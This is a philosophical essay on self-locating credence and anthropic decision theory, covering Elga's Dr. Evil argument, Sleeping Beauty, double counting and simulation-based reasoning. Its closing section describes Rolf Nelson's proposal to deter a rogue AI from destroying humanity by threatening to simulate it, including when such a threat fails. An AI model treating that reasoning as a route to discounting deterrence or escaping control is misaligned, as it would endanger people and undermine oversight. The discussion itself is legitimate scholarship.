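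Elga defends this third claim with the coma variant. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows at once that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, which is the information in claim (3). Elga argues that this person's credence in heads should be 10%, as it was the night before, because he knew all along that someone would wake in this state however the coin landed. If he could trust his memories of being Al, he could announce with relief that he had escaped the coma. But the duplicate would then be entitled to the same relief, which Elga thinks is plainly wrong.

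The rest is algebra. Let HA, HD, TA and TD now stand for Al's credences in the four possibilities. Claims (2) and (3) become

HA/(HA + TA) = 0.1 and HA/(HA + TD) = 0.1

so TA and TD must be equal. Tails has a total credence of 0.9, which makes each of them 0.45. Putting 0.45 into the first equation gives HA = 0.05. By claim (1), heads has a total of 0.1, so HD is also 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45, or one half.

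In an appendix, Elga extends the argument to any pair of similar centred worlds. For the keeper and her 999 copies, the extended argument supports spreading belief evenly over all thousand.

### Whether the derivation is circular

Most of the criticism concerns the coma. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, ask what happens if Al doesn't assume equal credence from the start. Let a be his credence that he is Al when both men wake. Bayes' theorem then gives

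P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This equals 0.1 only if a is one half. If Al is instead 90% confident that he is Al, 0.1a and 0.9(1 − a) are both 0.09, so his credence in heads should rise to 50% when he wakes in the coma case. These credences are consistent, since running the derivation with 50% in place of 10% returns the 90% he started with.

On this account, Elga is wrong that Al has neither gained nor lost relevant information, because Al no longer knows who he is and his identity now depends completely on the coin. Azhar and colleagues conclude that claim (3) presupposes the principle it is meant to support. They report that Elga replied by email that the argument is not circular if one accepts (3) as an undefended premise with some appeal of its own. They agree, but say (3) has no such appeal for them.

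The derivation can still persuade someone who finds Elga's remark about the coma convincing before considering equal credence. It is unlikely to persuade a reader who leans towards being Al, because that reader will take waking up as evidence about how the coin landed. Azhar and colleagues nonetheless regard equal credence as a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, provided he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

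Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to a famous mistake about a game show. A prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks one, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a swap. Many people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize, so they keep their first choice. Swapping wins two times in three, because the host's choice depended on where the prize was. Al's situation seems similar because the coin determines which man wakes, so waking could be evidence about the coin. But the contestant knows that each door started with a one in three chance, while there is no agreed starting credence for Al that he is Al. If that credence is one half, waking gives him no evidence about the coin. Marcoci's objection therefore also seems to depend on the disputed credence.

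### Refusing to give a number

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) doubts that Dr. Evil should have an exact credence about whether he is the duplicate. He relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because he doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Nuclear attack this century is a case of uncertainty, because nobody has comparable grounds for giving it an exact probability. Weatherson thinks that an agent who doesn't know which instance he is also faces uncertainty, and that Elga treats this as if it were roulette.

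Weatherson illustrates what this means for the coma with a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a field of six. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses, so her credence that he rolled a two is exactly one in six. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won, and she has no idea how likely that was, so her credence that he rolled a two becomes vague. Weatherson says that having no reason to raise or lower a credence is not a reason to keep it where it was. Al's credence in heads could become vague when he wakes, as Jane's did, because the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

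Dr. Evil could instead assign the same range of credences, say from 0.2 to 0.8, to being Dup and to being Dr. Evil. This treats the two possibilities alike without assigning one half to either. Builes replies that any such range is arbitrary, since nobody could explain why it should start at 0.2 rather than 0.19. The least arbitrary range runs from 0 to 1. But then, on the usual reading of such ranges, Dr. Evil isn't strictly more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is Dr. Evil, which is hard to accept.

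Weatherson also argues that equal credence leads to incoherence with infinitely many duplicates. Suppose a villain makes infinitely many copies of a woman named Morgan and numbers them. Equal credence requires her to give each number a probability of zero, even though she is certain that she has one of them. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities, even infinitely many, must add up to the probability that one of them is true. Builes is willing to give up the rule, but he also offers a version of the equal-credence principle that applies only when a world contains finitely many candidates.

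That version may not be enough for another of Weatherson's cases. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he makes two duplicates of Odysseus and rolls again. On a six he tortures both duplicates, and on any other number he makes two duplicates of each, continuing this way until a six comes up. Odysseus should put his chance of torture at one in six if he goes by the die, but above one half if he goes by the share of Odysseuses who are tortured, which is two of three if the six comes on the second roll and four of seven if it comes on the third. Each of these groups is finite, so the restricted principle still applies. The puzzle seems a serious problem for equal credence as a general rule, although it doesn't directly affect the case in which Dr. Evil has exactly one duplicate.

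Another of Weatherson's objections concerns evidence. Some philosophers think that a person's evidence includes whatever she knows. On their view, the man on the moon might have evidence that he is on the moon, while Dup lacks that evidence without being able to notice. Builes words his principle so that it covers only possibilities compatible with one's evidence, whatever evidence turns out to be. This protects the principle but may not save the argument for surrender. If the original's evidence does include being on the moon, he can rule out being Dup, and the principle no longer requires him to give the two possibilities equal credence, although Dup would feel the same reassurance.

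### Favouring the original

Other philosophers would allow Dr. Evil to have an exact credence well below one half. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) contrasts his situation with that of someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. Biological processes determine when a person wakes, so her credences can reflect how those processes usually behave. No process determines which of the two bodies Dr. Evil ends up in. There are physical facts about the man on the moon and the man in the laboratory, but no further facts for a credence to reflect. Adlam concludes that any credence is rationally permitted as long as it is consistent with his others.

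*Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) considers a more definite alternative, in which people favour the possibility that they are not deceived. The main motivation comes from cosmology. Some cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and exist only for a moment while having a random experience. If most observers with your evidence are like that, indifference requires you either to reject the cosmology or to conclude that you are probably hallucinating.

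Dogramaci and colleagues represent the bias by multiplying the probability of being any deceived person by a discount factor below 1. Dup is certainly deceived, since he believes he is on the moon. With a factor of 0.1, Dr. Evil would consider himself ten times as likely to be the original as Dup, so his credence in being Dup would be 1/11, or about 9%.

The bias has a drawback, however. In one case from Dogramaci and colleagues, someone is in a green room on Monday and dies that night. If a fair coin then lands heads, someone is born on Tuesday into a white room under green light, and so is deceived about the walls. If it lands tails, the new person's room really is green. Given that today is Monday, you should surely be 50% confident that the coin will land heads. But the person in the white room gets only a tenth of the weight of each of the others, so the overall prior probability of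 heads is 1.1/3.1, or about 35%, even though the coin is fair. Dogramaci and colleagues leave open whether this drawback is too serious to accept.

Builes also argues against favouring oneself in this way. Suppose two people have the same evidence, and one of them is about to be tortured. If each thinks she is probably the safe one, each must also think the other is probably the victim. They then disagree about who will suffer, although neither has any information the other lacks. Dr. Evil and Dup are in almost exactly this situation. The disagreement is awkward, but someone who already thinks self-trust is reasonable may accept it.

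### How much credence the threat needs

For all the attention to one half, Dr. Evil may have reason to surrender at a much lower credence. Let d be his credence that he is Dup. Let T be how much worse torture is for him than the good treatment Dup gets for surrendering, and let V be what the plan is worth to him if he is the original. If he refuses, he has a probability d of suffering T. If he surrenders, he has a probability 1 − d of giving up V. A selfish Dr. Evil should surrender when

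dT > (1 − d)V

which is the same as d > V/(V + T). This last fraction is the break-even credence. If torture would be three times as bad as losing the plan, it is one quarter. If torture would be 99 times as bad, it is only 1%.

At equal credence, he surrenders if T is greater than V. If he discounts Dup by a factor of 0.1, he surrenders if T is greater than 10V. Someone who has planned the destruction of the Earth for years might well refuse with that discount, but the Force could make the torture worse or build more duplicates. With N duplicates and a discount factor of k, he surrenders when kNT > V, so ten duplicates would cancel a factor of 0.1. The Force fails against a selfish Dr. Evil only if his credence that he is Dup stays near zero. Schwarz accepts this result because he lets Dr. Evil keep his prior confidence about where he is, and he concludes that Dr. Evil "should be unimpressed".

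Weatherson's vague credences may not save the plan either. If Dr. Evil's credence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, some values in that range favour surrender and others favour refusal, so he needs another way to decide. One cautious rule is to avoid the worst possible result. The worst result of refusing is torture and the worst result of surrendering is losing the plan, so he surrenders whenever T is greater than V. He reaches the same decision as Elga's Dr. Evil without accepting the indifference principle.

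(If the laboratory is on Earth, there is a further twist. A selfish Dup also wants the real bomb to stay unlaunched. For an evidential agent, refusing is bad news about what the man on the moon will do, so the explosion belongs in T along with the torture.)

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could use the same trick in his defence. Before the letter arrives, he could install hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same state as him and each facing torture if it surrenders. When he reads the letter, he should then be confident that he is one of those brains, and he should refuse to surrender. Remembering that he built them doesn't help, because the brains have that memory too. The memory is good evidence that the brains exist, but not that he is the one who built them. The Force could have prepared thousands of brains of its own, and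 Dr. Evil could have responded with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race". *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), which reaches one of Elga's other conclusions about self-location in a different way, also finds it somewhat unsettling that the principle favours situations with many duplicates.

### A Dr. Evil with different values

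Suppose Dr. Evil cares only about whether the Earth is destroyed. Like the keeper who cares only about the outer world, he gives no weight to a copy's suffering, even if he is the copy. He loses (1 − d)V in expectation by surrendering and nothing by refusing, so he refuses as long as d is less than 1.

This Dr. Evil can accept every step of Elga's argument about belief. He might be 99.9999% sure that he is Dup and expect the torture to begin in ten minutes, but he would still refuse to surrender, because his choice affects what he wants only in the one-in-a-million case that he is Dr. Evil. The disputes over the coin, the coma and the Boltzmann brains don't affect his decision. Dup would refuse too, and the Force would have to carry out its threat or break its word.

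Now suppose that Dr. Evil gives both men's suffering equal weight and counts the plan's success once. He and Dup will choose alike, as the keeper and her copies did, so an evidential or updateless Dr. Evil surrenders when T is greater than V. The instantiation-weighted keeper gives in under the same condition when there is a single copy. Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup doesn't affect this condition, because the outcomes are equally good or bad whichever man he is.

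A causal Dr. Evil with the same concern for both men still needs his credence about which man he is. He treats the other man's choice as fixed, so the effect of his own act depends on whether he is Dup, who can prevent the torture, or the original, who can save the plan. He therefore compares dT with (1 − d)V, as the selfish Dr. Evil does.

If they give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and to being Dup, all of these agents except the one who cares only about the Earth surrender when T is greater than V. If there are N duplicates, they surrender when NT is greater than V. Someone who saw only the surrender couldn't tell whether Dr. Evil feared for himself or pitied Dup. Adlam holds that credences about which of the two one is merely encode an agent's practical goals.

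If Dr. Evil looked out of a window and saw the real Earth from the real moon while Dup's window stayed dark, a selfish Dr. Evil would launch the bomb. One who cared about both men would still want to spare Dup, but he could also launch without making the torture any more likely. The Force has promised to respond only to what Dup does, and because the two men would no longer be in the same state, Dr. Evil's choice would no longer show what Dup will choose. To deter him, the Force would have to use Dup as an ordinary hostage, whose treatment depends on what Dr. Evil himself does.

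## Is the weight on a copy a belief or a value?

The reservoir keeper's choices can be as ambiguous as Dr. Evil's surrender. When she acts as though her copies count for a great deal, she may believe that she is probably one of them, or she may believe that she probably isn't but still give their experiences or earnings a lot of weight. The first is a credence and the second a preference, but each enters her decision as a number that multiplies a payoff, so an onlooker who sees only her choices may not be able to tell which explains them.

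### What Sleeping Beauty would pay

Armstrong works through this ambiguity with the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga published in 2000. Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

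"Halfers" say the probability of heads is one half, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing since. "Thirders" say it is one third, because there are three wakings she can't tell apart and only one of them follows heads. Thirders are applying the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers in one's situation. Halfers are applying the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, which doesn't change the probabilities of the worlds and then treats Beauty as randomly chosen from the observers in whichever world is actual.

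The debate over the Sleeping Beauty problem continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams. Her credence in heads is one half during the dream and falls below one half when she learns that someone has woken her today. Ackermans derives this from principles that Lewisian halfers already accept.

Armstrong puts the question of credence aside and asks what Beauty would pay. Each time she wakes, the researchers offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Let its price be y, and suppose first that she has a non-indexical goal, so that all profits go to a single cause. After heads she buys one coupon and loses y. After tails she buys two and gains 2(1 − y). Her expected profit is

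½ × 2(1 − y) − ½ × y = 1 − 3y/2

so she buys at any price below two thirds of a pound. A thirder who thought only about the coupon in front of her would pay the same. But the calculation contains no credence of one third. It uses the coin's chance of one half, and the extra weight on tails comes from the second coupon.

An altruist who adds up the welfare of every waking also pays up to two thirds of a pound. One who averages over her wakings gains 1 − y after tails, no matter how many coupons she buys, and loses y after heads. Her expected profit is ½ − y, so she pays at most 50 pence, as a halfer would.

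Selfish agents can also differ in whom they care about, though the difference is less obvious. In one version of the problem, nobody exists before the coin toss. After heads, a machine creates either Beauty or an identical woman called Snow White, with equal chances. After tails, it creates both. Beauty is offered a bet that costs y and returns 1 after tails. If she is physically selfish, she cares only about one particular body, so a world in which only Snow White exists is worth nothing to her. She loses y with probability ¼ and gains 1 − y with probability ½, so she pays up to two thirds. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whichever woman exists after heads, since that woman's mind is just like hers, but only about herself after tails. She loses y with probability ½ and gains 1 − y with probability ½, so she pays up to one half. Armstrong suspects from this that selfishness isn't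 a stable concept.

Armstrong supports these prices with three principles, not with credences. The first is that an agent can commit her later selves to a choice if they share her preferences and remember the commitment. The second is that the right choice does not depend on how the problem came about, so the result also applies to women whom a machine has just created. The third is that if two problems allow the same joint decisions, with the same utilities for everyone, the agents should decide alike in both. Only the selfish cases need the third principle, and Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist could reject it because it tacitly relies on evidential reasoning. His prices for selfish agents are therefore less secure than the others.

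Beauty's choices also don't reveal which decision theory she follows. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, she can take a bet that wins $60 after heads and loses $80 in total after tails, or $40 at each waking. An evidential halfer knows that she will choose alike on both days, so she expects ½ × 60 − ½ × 80, a loss of $10, and refuses. A causal thirder counts only the $40 she would lose by accepting at this waking, but she gives tails a credence of two thirds, so she expects a loss of about $7 and also refuses. A causal halfer accepts because she expects to gain $10. Refusing fits at least two combinations of credence and decision theory, and Armstrong notes that these two generally behave alike.

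Some notorious conclusions look less strange once preferences can justify bets that would otherwise require extreme credences. Suppose physics leaves it open whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts the self-indication assumption declares the larger universe all but certain and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. Nick Bostrom calls this character the Presumptuous Philosopher. Now suppose the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, since he collects one prize at most. A philosopher who adds up everyone's winnings should accept the enormous odds even if he isn't at all confident that the universe is large, because if it is, a trillion trillion philosophers win together.

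An averaging altruist can mislead onlookers in the opposite direction. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and ten times as many people will ever live if it does. She can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. A pound raises the average ten times as much in the small population as in the large one, and only the coin-toss coupon can pay out in the small one. She therefore values the coin-toss coupon five and a half times as highly as the other. This makes her appear to expect extinction, though she gives it the same even chance as everyone else.

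### Copies in one world, the original in another

So far the keeper and her copies have lived in the same world. Suppose now that they exclude each other. With probability q, no keeper exists in the outer world and a simulator there runs N copies of her. Otherwise there is no simulator, and the original sits alone at her desk. For each copy that opens its sluice, the simulator does something in the outer world that she values at x. The original loses c if she opens hers. (Elga's principle can't tell her how likely she is to be a copy, since it compares only positions within one world.)

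All the possible keepers are in the same state, so one policy covers them. A keeper who adds up the payments expects qNx from opening the sluice in the simulator's world and a loss of (1 − q)c in the other. She complies when

qNx > (1 − q)c

A keeper who judges each world by how much its instances earn on average divides Nx by N. She complies when

qx > (1 − q)c

and N has dropped out. Take q = 0.01, N = 1,000 and x = c = 1. The keeper who adds compares 10 with 0.99 and opens the sluice. The keeper who averages compares 0.01 with 0.99 and leaves it shut, as she would for a million copies or a billion. The first would comply at any q above 1 in 1,001, and the second only if the simulator's world were more likely than not.

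Now consider a keeper who attends only to what her own sluice brings about. If r is her credence that she is a copy, she complies when rx > (1 − r)c. Under the self-indication assumption,

r = qN/(qN + 1 − q)

which is 10/10.99, or about 91 per cent. Putting this into her condition gives qNx > (1 − q)c, the rule of the keeper who adds. If she leaves the odds of the two worlds as they were, r is 0.01 and she follows the rule of the keeper who averages. An open sluice could therefore mean "I am probably a copy". It could also mean "I am probably not a copy, but if the copies exist there are a thousand payments to collect". No choice of q, N, x and c would separate these two keepers, because their conditions are the same inequality.

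A window can't show whether the keeper had been acting on a belief about herself or on a concern for the copies' earnings. If she sees the outer world through it, she learns both that she is the original and that there are no copies in this case, so either way she no longer has a reason to open the sluice. In Dr. Evil's case, a window could distinguish a selfish Dr. Evil from one who pitied Dup, provided that the Force made Dup's treatment depend on what Dr. Evil himself did.

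Some choices do reveal a preference rather than a belief. In Wei Dai's example, servers run 100 identical copies of everyone, and the operators can either keep one copy of each person for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100. If they pick the surviving copy at random, a resident who cares only about herself has no reason to prefer either plan, because each gives her a 1 per cent chance of surviving. Anybody who firmly prefers the certain copy must care how survival is spread across the copies. No credence about which copy she is can represent that concern, because the copies all exist together and what happens to one can affect how much another matters.

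An averaging keeper also has less protection from large N than the second inequality suggests. Armstrong shows that an averaging Beauty pays more for her coupon as she cares about more people, approaching the two thirds that the adding Beauty pays. The same thing happens at the reservoir. Suppose the keeper averages over her instances and M bystanders, who exist in either world and whom the offer doesn't affect. She complies when

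qNx/(N + M) > (1 − q)c/(1 + M)

With the figures above, 109 bystanders are enough to make her open the sluice. Adding a thousand copies to a large population barely changes the number she divides by, but their payments still add up. Averaging protects her against large N only if she cares about hardly anyone besides herself and her copies.

### Counting the copies twice

A keeper can let the number of copies affect either her credence or the payoff she attributes to her choice. If she does both, she counts the copies twice. The four ways of combining the two give the following results when q = 0.01, N = 10 and x = c = 1, each to be compared with an expected loss of 0.99.

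| Weight on the simulator's world | Credits her choice with one payment | Credits her choice with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| q, unchanged | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| q times the number of copies | 0.1 | 1 |

A keeper who wants the payments themselves should compare 0.1 with 0.99 and refuse. The keeper in the bottom right corner compares 1 with 0.99 and opens the sluice. Out of 1,000 worlds that match the probabilities, ten have simulators. The copies in those ten worlds number 100 in total and earn 100 between them. In each of the other 990 worlds, an original loses 1, so her policy loses 890 overall.

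The error is easy to make because it combines the self-indication assumption, which many philosophers defend, with the fact that all ten copies will do whatever the keeper does. A keeper who accepts both can still avoid the error if she credits herself with only a tenth of what the ten copies jointly earn. Armstrong observes that an agent's decision depends on how much responsibility it takes for a joint choice, as well as on its credences and decision theory.

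The same error can occur without a simulator. The post *EDT with updating double counts* (EDT stands for evidential decision theory) gives the example of an agent who thinks a mathematical statement has an even chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time outputs "true", so the agent should bet at 99 per cent. But suppose many copies of the agent have calculators that err independently, and the agent cares about all their winnings. After updating to odds of 99 to 1, it notices that 99 per cent of the copies will bet the same way if the statement is true, but only 1 per cent will if it is false. Multiplying its odds by this second ratio of 99 to 1 gives 9,801 to 1, so it bets as though it were 99.99 per cent sure.

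A bookmaker can turn the same habit into a guaranteed profit. Suppose Beauty is an evidential thirder. On Sunday he offers her a bet that pays her $25 after heads and costs her $25 after tails. She considers this fair, and he adds a dollar so that she accepts. At each waking he offers a second bet, which costs her $30 after heads and pays her $10 after tails. She gives tails a probability of two thirds and knows that after tails she will collect twice, so she expects to gain ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 30, or about $3, and accepts. After heads she has won $25 and lost $30. After tails she has lost $25 and won $20. Either way she loses $5 on the bets, or $4 after counting the added dollar.

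A commenter on *EDT with updating double counts* describes another scheme, in which such an agent prefers to buy something and copy itself. The commenter calls this a pretty decisive argument against the theory, though some adjusted version might escape it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends agents who combine evidential reasoning with the self-indication assumption against the objections from sure losses and double counting. One possible defence is that Sunday's Beauty has no authority over Monday's, who has different credences and should act on them.

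That defence has some force for an agent who cares mainly about its current instance, but it is much weaker for a keeper with outer-world utility. The 890 she loses across those thousand worlds is farmland and water, which she values the same before and after she sits down at her desk, and she can foresee the loss. She would do better to choose her policy first and leave out the extra weight.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor

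In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs one copy of the agent and fills the large box if the copy leaves the small one, a causal agent's choice depends on whose money it values. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the idea that such an agent might leave the small box back to at least 2005. With a credence of one half in being the copy, and a concern for the original's money, leaving the small box is better by

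0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

If the agent values only what its own instance gets, it takes both boxes because doing so gives it an even chance of an extra $1,000, an expected gain of $500.

When the keeper's copies were threatened, outer-world utility made her unresponsive because she placed no value on suffering inside the simulation. Here it makes the agent more responsive, because the copy's choice determines what happens in the outer world. A causal agent that cares about the original's bank balance would leave the small box even if it had only a 1 in 1,000 credence in being the copy, since the break-even point is 1 in 1,001. To persuade a causal agent that cares only about itself to leave the small box, the predictor would have to give the copy something it values more than $1,000.

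(An evidential agent leaves the small box even if it is selfish. If it is the original, leaving the small box is a sign that a million dollars are waiting for it.)

Halfers and thirders disagree again when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the large box at random, and if it lands tails, the predictor runs the copy and fills the box as before. Overall, it is right 75 per cent of the time. The agent could be in any of three positions: the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy. A thirder gives each position a credence of one third, while a halfer gives one half to being the original after heads and a quarter to each of the other two.

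With $1,000 in the small box, the causal thirder and the causal halfer both leave it. With $400,000 in it, they choose differently. An agent who leaves the small box expects $750,000, and one who takes both boxes expects $650,000, so leaving it is the better policy. The causal thirder leaves it, because a third of a million dollars is more than two thirds of $400,000. The causal halfer takes both, because a quarter of a million is less than three quarters of $400,000. When exact copying is the only link between an agent and its surroundings, causal reasoning with thirder credences always permits the policy that looks best in advance. This combination is the bottom left corner of the table, where the keeper weights the worlds by the number of instances and credits her choice with one payment.

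Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors that don't literally run the agent, and their own example shows its limits. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model Theodora's behaviour as if Theodora ran three copies of her at each decision and, five times in six, did what most of them did. In this model there are six copies and one Dorothea, so she gives a credence of 6/7 to being a copy. Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, and once she expects to follow it, causal reasoning gives her no reason to change. But the same is true if she expects always to defect, or to cooperate with a probability of 0.36, which is the worst policy available. The adjusted credences allow a causal agent to do well, but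 they don't ensure that it will. If Theodora's behaviour jumped suddenly as Dorothea's changed, there might be no reasonable credences that allowed a causal agent to do well.

### Where an altruist's influence lies

An altruist who suspects that she has many simulated copies must decide how much to act for their sake and how much for the original's. One answer is to act as if she is the original, whatever the odds. In Michael Vassar's version of this argument, a man who thinks he is Napoleon should behave like Napoleon because, although most people who think so are in mental institutions, his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

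In 2010, Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He held that a person should consider herself to be all of her copies, both the one in 2010 and those in later simulations of that year, and make one decision for the whole group, rather than assign probabilities to being each copy. Her preferences then determine which copies' consequences matter most. If she thinks the 2010 copy's choices have the most far-reaching consequences, she can act mostly as if it were the only copy.

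He later called this answer technically correct but incomplete, and imagined a device that will tell him tomorrow at midnight whether he is in a simulation. Deciding on behalf of every copy doesn't settle what any of them should expect from the device, and most people's preferences depend on such expectations. Someone who dreads being tortured in an hour might wonder whether to spend the hour making copies who will be spared, so that she can expect to be one of them. Choosing a policy for the whole group doesn't determine whether that would be a comfort.

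For an impartial altruist, though, the two ways of thinking can lead to the same conclusion. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) compares efforts to help beings now, such as converting lawns to gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there, with efforts to improve the far future, such as spreading the view that detailed simulations of ecosystems are wrong. Simulating a planet for a few decades takes far less computing power than simulating the vast civilisation that might follow, so he assumes that only the original's choices can affect a far future, while short-term help works in every simulation that includes the beings it is meant for.

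Suppose an altruist has one instance on the real Earth and one on each of three simulated Earths. Let A be the good the original does by working for the far future, and B the good any instance does by helping now. If she thinks of herself as one instance, she has a one-in-four chance of being the original, so she compares A/4 with B. If she thinks of herself as all four, the far-future work succeeds once and the short-term help four times, so she compares A with 4B. Tomasik runs the full calculation both ways and gets identical ratios.

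The comparison therefore depends on how many copies there are and how much each can do. The far future might contain so much experience that A is far larger than everything else. But a civilisation with more computing power can also run more simulations of its past, so the number of copies grows along with A. If it spends a fixed share of that power on such simulations, the advantage of far-future work levels off.

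Tomasik then offers figures he admits are rough. He guesses that influencing a unit of experience in the far future matters 10,000 times as much as influencing one today, mainly because some far-future experience may be extremely intense, but is 1,000 times harder. He also guesses that a millionth of all the experience that advanced civilisations compute belongs to simulated planets at about our stage. Together, these guesses make far-future work ten million times as valuable as helping now. The millionth is the least certain of them, since he thinks the share could be close to 100 per cent or below one part in 10¹⁵. Even if it were close to 100 per cent, his other two guesses would still make far-future work ten times as valuable. Helping now is more valuable only if he has also overestimated how much far-future experience matters or underestimated how hard it is to influence. The argument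 makes much more difference to claims that the far future matters 10³⁰ times as much.

Tomasik argues that short-term help has astronomical stakes because the altruist's choice recurs in an astronomical number of copies. This is his reply to the objection that a small chance of being the original is enough to favor helping the long-term future, since the original's stakes are astronomical. Carlsmith also counts simulation arguments among the considerations that disrupt the usual case for putting the long-term future first.

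This reasoning works only for an altruist with instantiation-weighted utility, because most of the insects and people she helps in the short term live inside simulations. If she cares only about the outer world, gravel on three simulated lawns is worth nothing to her, and she compares A with B once, as if the copies didn't exist. The copies would matter to her if someone outside the simulations acted on what they did, for example if a successful civilisation gave planets in exchange for their cooperation.

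Wei Dai has since moved towards the copies. In a comment written about 15 years after the first, which puts it in or around 2025, he says that influencing the world through his simulated copies and influencing it through the unsimulated ones have become about equally important in his mind. He gives four reasons:

- There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and so more simulations containing him than he had thought.
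- Simulators could have many motives besides curiosity about their ancestors, including acausal trade, research on other civilisations, entertainment and altruism.
- He has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely if he is in a simulation.
- Humanity is handling its situation badly, and in particular seems likely to go through the transition to advanced AI without its decision-makers attending to important philosophical and strategic ideas, so efforts to influence the unsimulated world are worth less.

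He now treats possible simulators as an extra audience when he thinks and writes. When another commenter asked how anyone could reason about universes with more computing power, he agreed that it was very difficult and said his view was only a best guess.

The first, second and fourth reasons fit his 2010 position easily, because the first two raise the number of simulated copies and the fourth lowers what the unsimulated ones can achieve. The third fits less easily, because it treats his good luck as evidence about whether he is in a simulation, and he had wanted to do without probabilities of that kind. He could restate it as a claim about numbers. If lives as fortunate as his occur mostly in simulations, then a decision he makes for everyone in his exact position is mostly a decision for simulated people.

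## Threats made through simulation

In 2007 Rolf Nelson posted a promise to a future AI on a mailing list called SL4. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) calls it the most explicit proposal for controlling a future AI by sending it a message in advance. For simplicity, Nelson supposed that only two futures were possible. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose goal is to calculate something to 400 decimal places. It is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson also supposed that nothing anyone does before 2040 can make either outcome more likely.

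Nelson promised that if the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it in about 2050 to make a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead. The copy would have the rogue AI's beliefs, goals and observations, and would run until it believed it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy went ahead, Nelson would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it relented, made itself friendly and found a harmless way to calculate, he would let it finish. A rogue AI in 2040 will have read the whole internet, including this promise, and it may spare humanity because it can't tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

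Nelson made a second promise that leaves the terms open. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which of the promises he could have made in 2007 would have worked best, and then behave as if he had made that one. The rogue AI would have to infer the terms itself, so this version comes close to an acausal offer.

Turchin points out that the rogue AI may doubt whether anyone will ever build a friendly AI, whether the friendly AI could model the rogue one, or whether Nelson will have any say over the friendly AI in 2050. Nelson himself says, on the page headed *Adam Elga on deterrence*, that people would have to be pretty lucky for the strategy to work, though he thinks the stakes may justify trying it. One of his worries is that the AI might destroy the world before it considers that it could be in a simulation.

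Measured against a world with no simulator, Nelson's deterrent is a promise, though a copy that already exists would see it as a threat. (People who discussed the idea later recast it as a trade.)

### Which rogue AI to copy

Nelson can't simulate every rogue AI that might have existed. One reply is that he only needs to simulate a random sample of the AIs that people might have built. A critic answers that there are far too many calculations an AI might want, such as large prime numbers, digits of pi, or an obscure constant, so any particular AI should think it very unlikely that someone has simulated it.

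An AI with an unusual goal will rarely be simulated, as the critic says, but it will also rarely exist outside a simulation. Suppose the friendly future has a 1 per cent chance, and the friendly AI in it runs ten simulations, each of a rogue AI drawn at random. Consider a rogue AI whose goal is shared by only one in a million. Out of a billion possible histories, ten million are friendly and contain 100 million simulations, about 100 of them of this kind of AI. The other 990 million histories each contain a rogue AI, about 990 of them of this kind. An AI that counts instances across histories, as the self-indication assumption recommends, should give itself a chance of 100 in 1,090, or about 9 per cent, of being simulated. If its goal were a thousand times rarer, both counts would shrink by the same factor and the chance would stay the same.

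The threat works only if the friendly AI simulates a sample of rogue AIs that resembles the ones people would really have built. If it overlooks some kind of goal entirely, a rogue AI that has that goal and knows about the oversight has no reason to comply.

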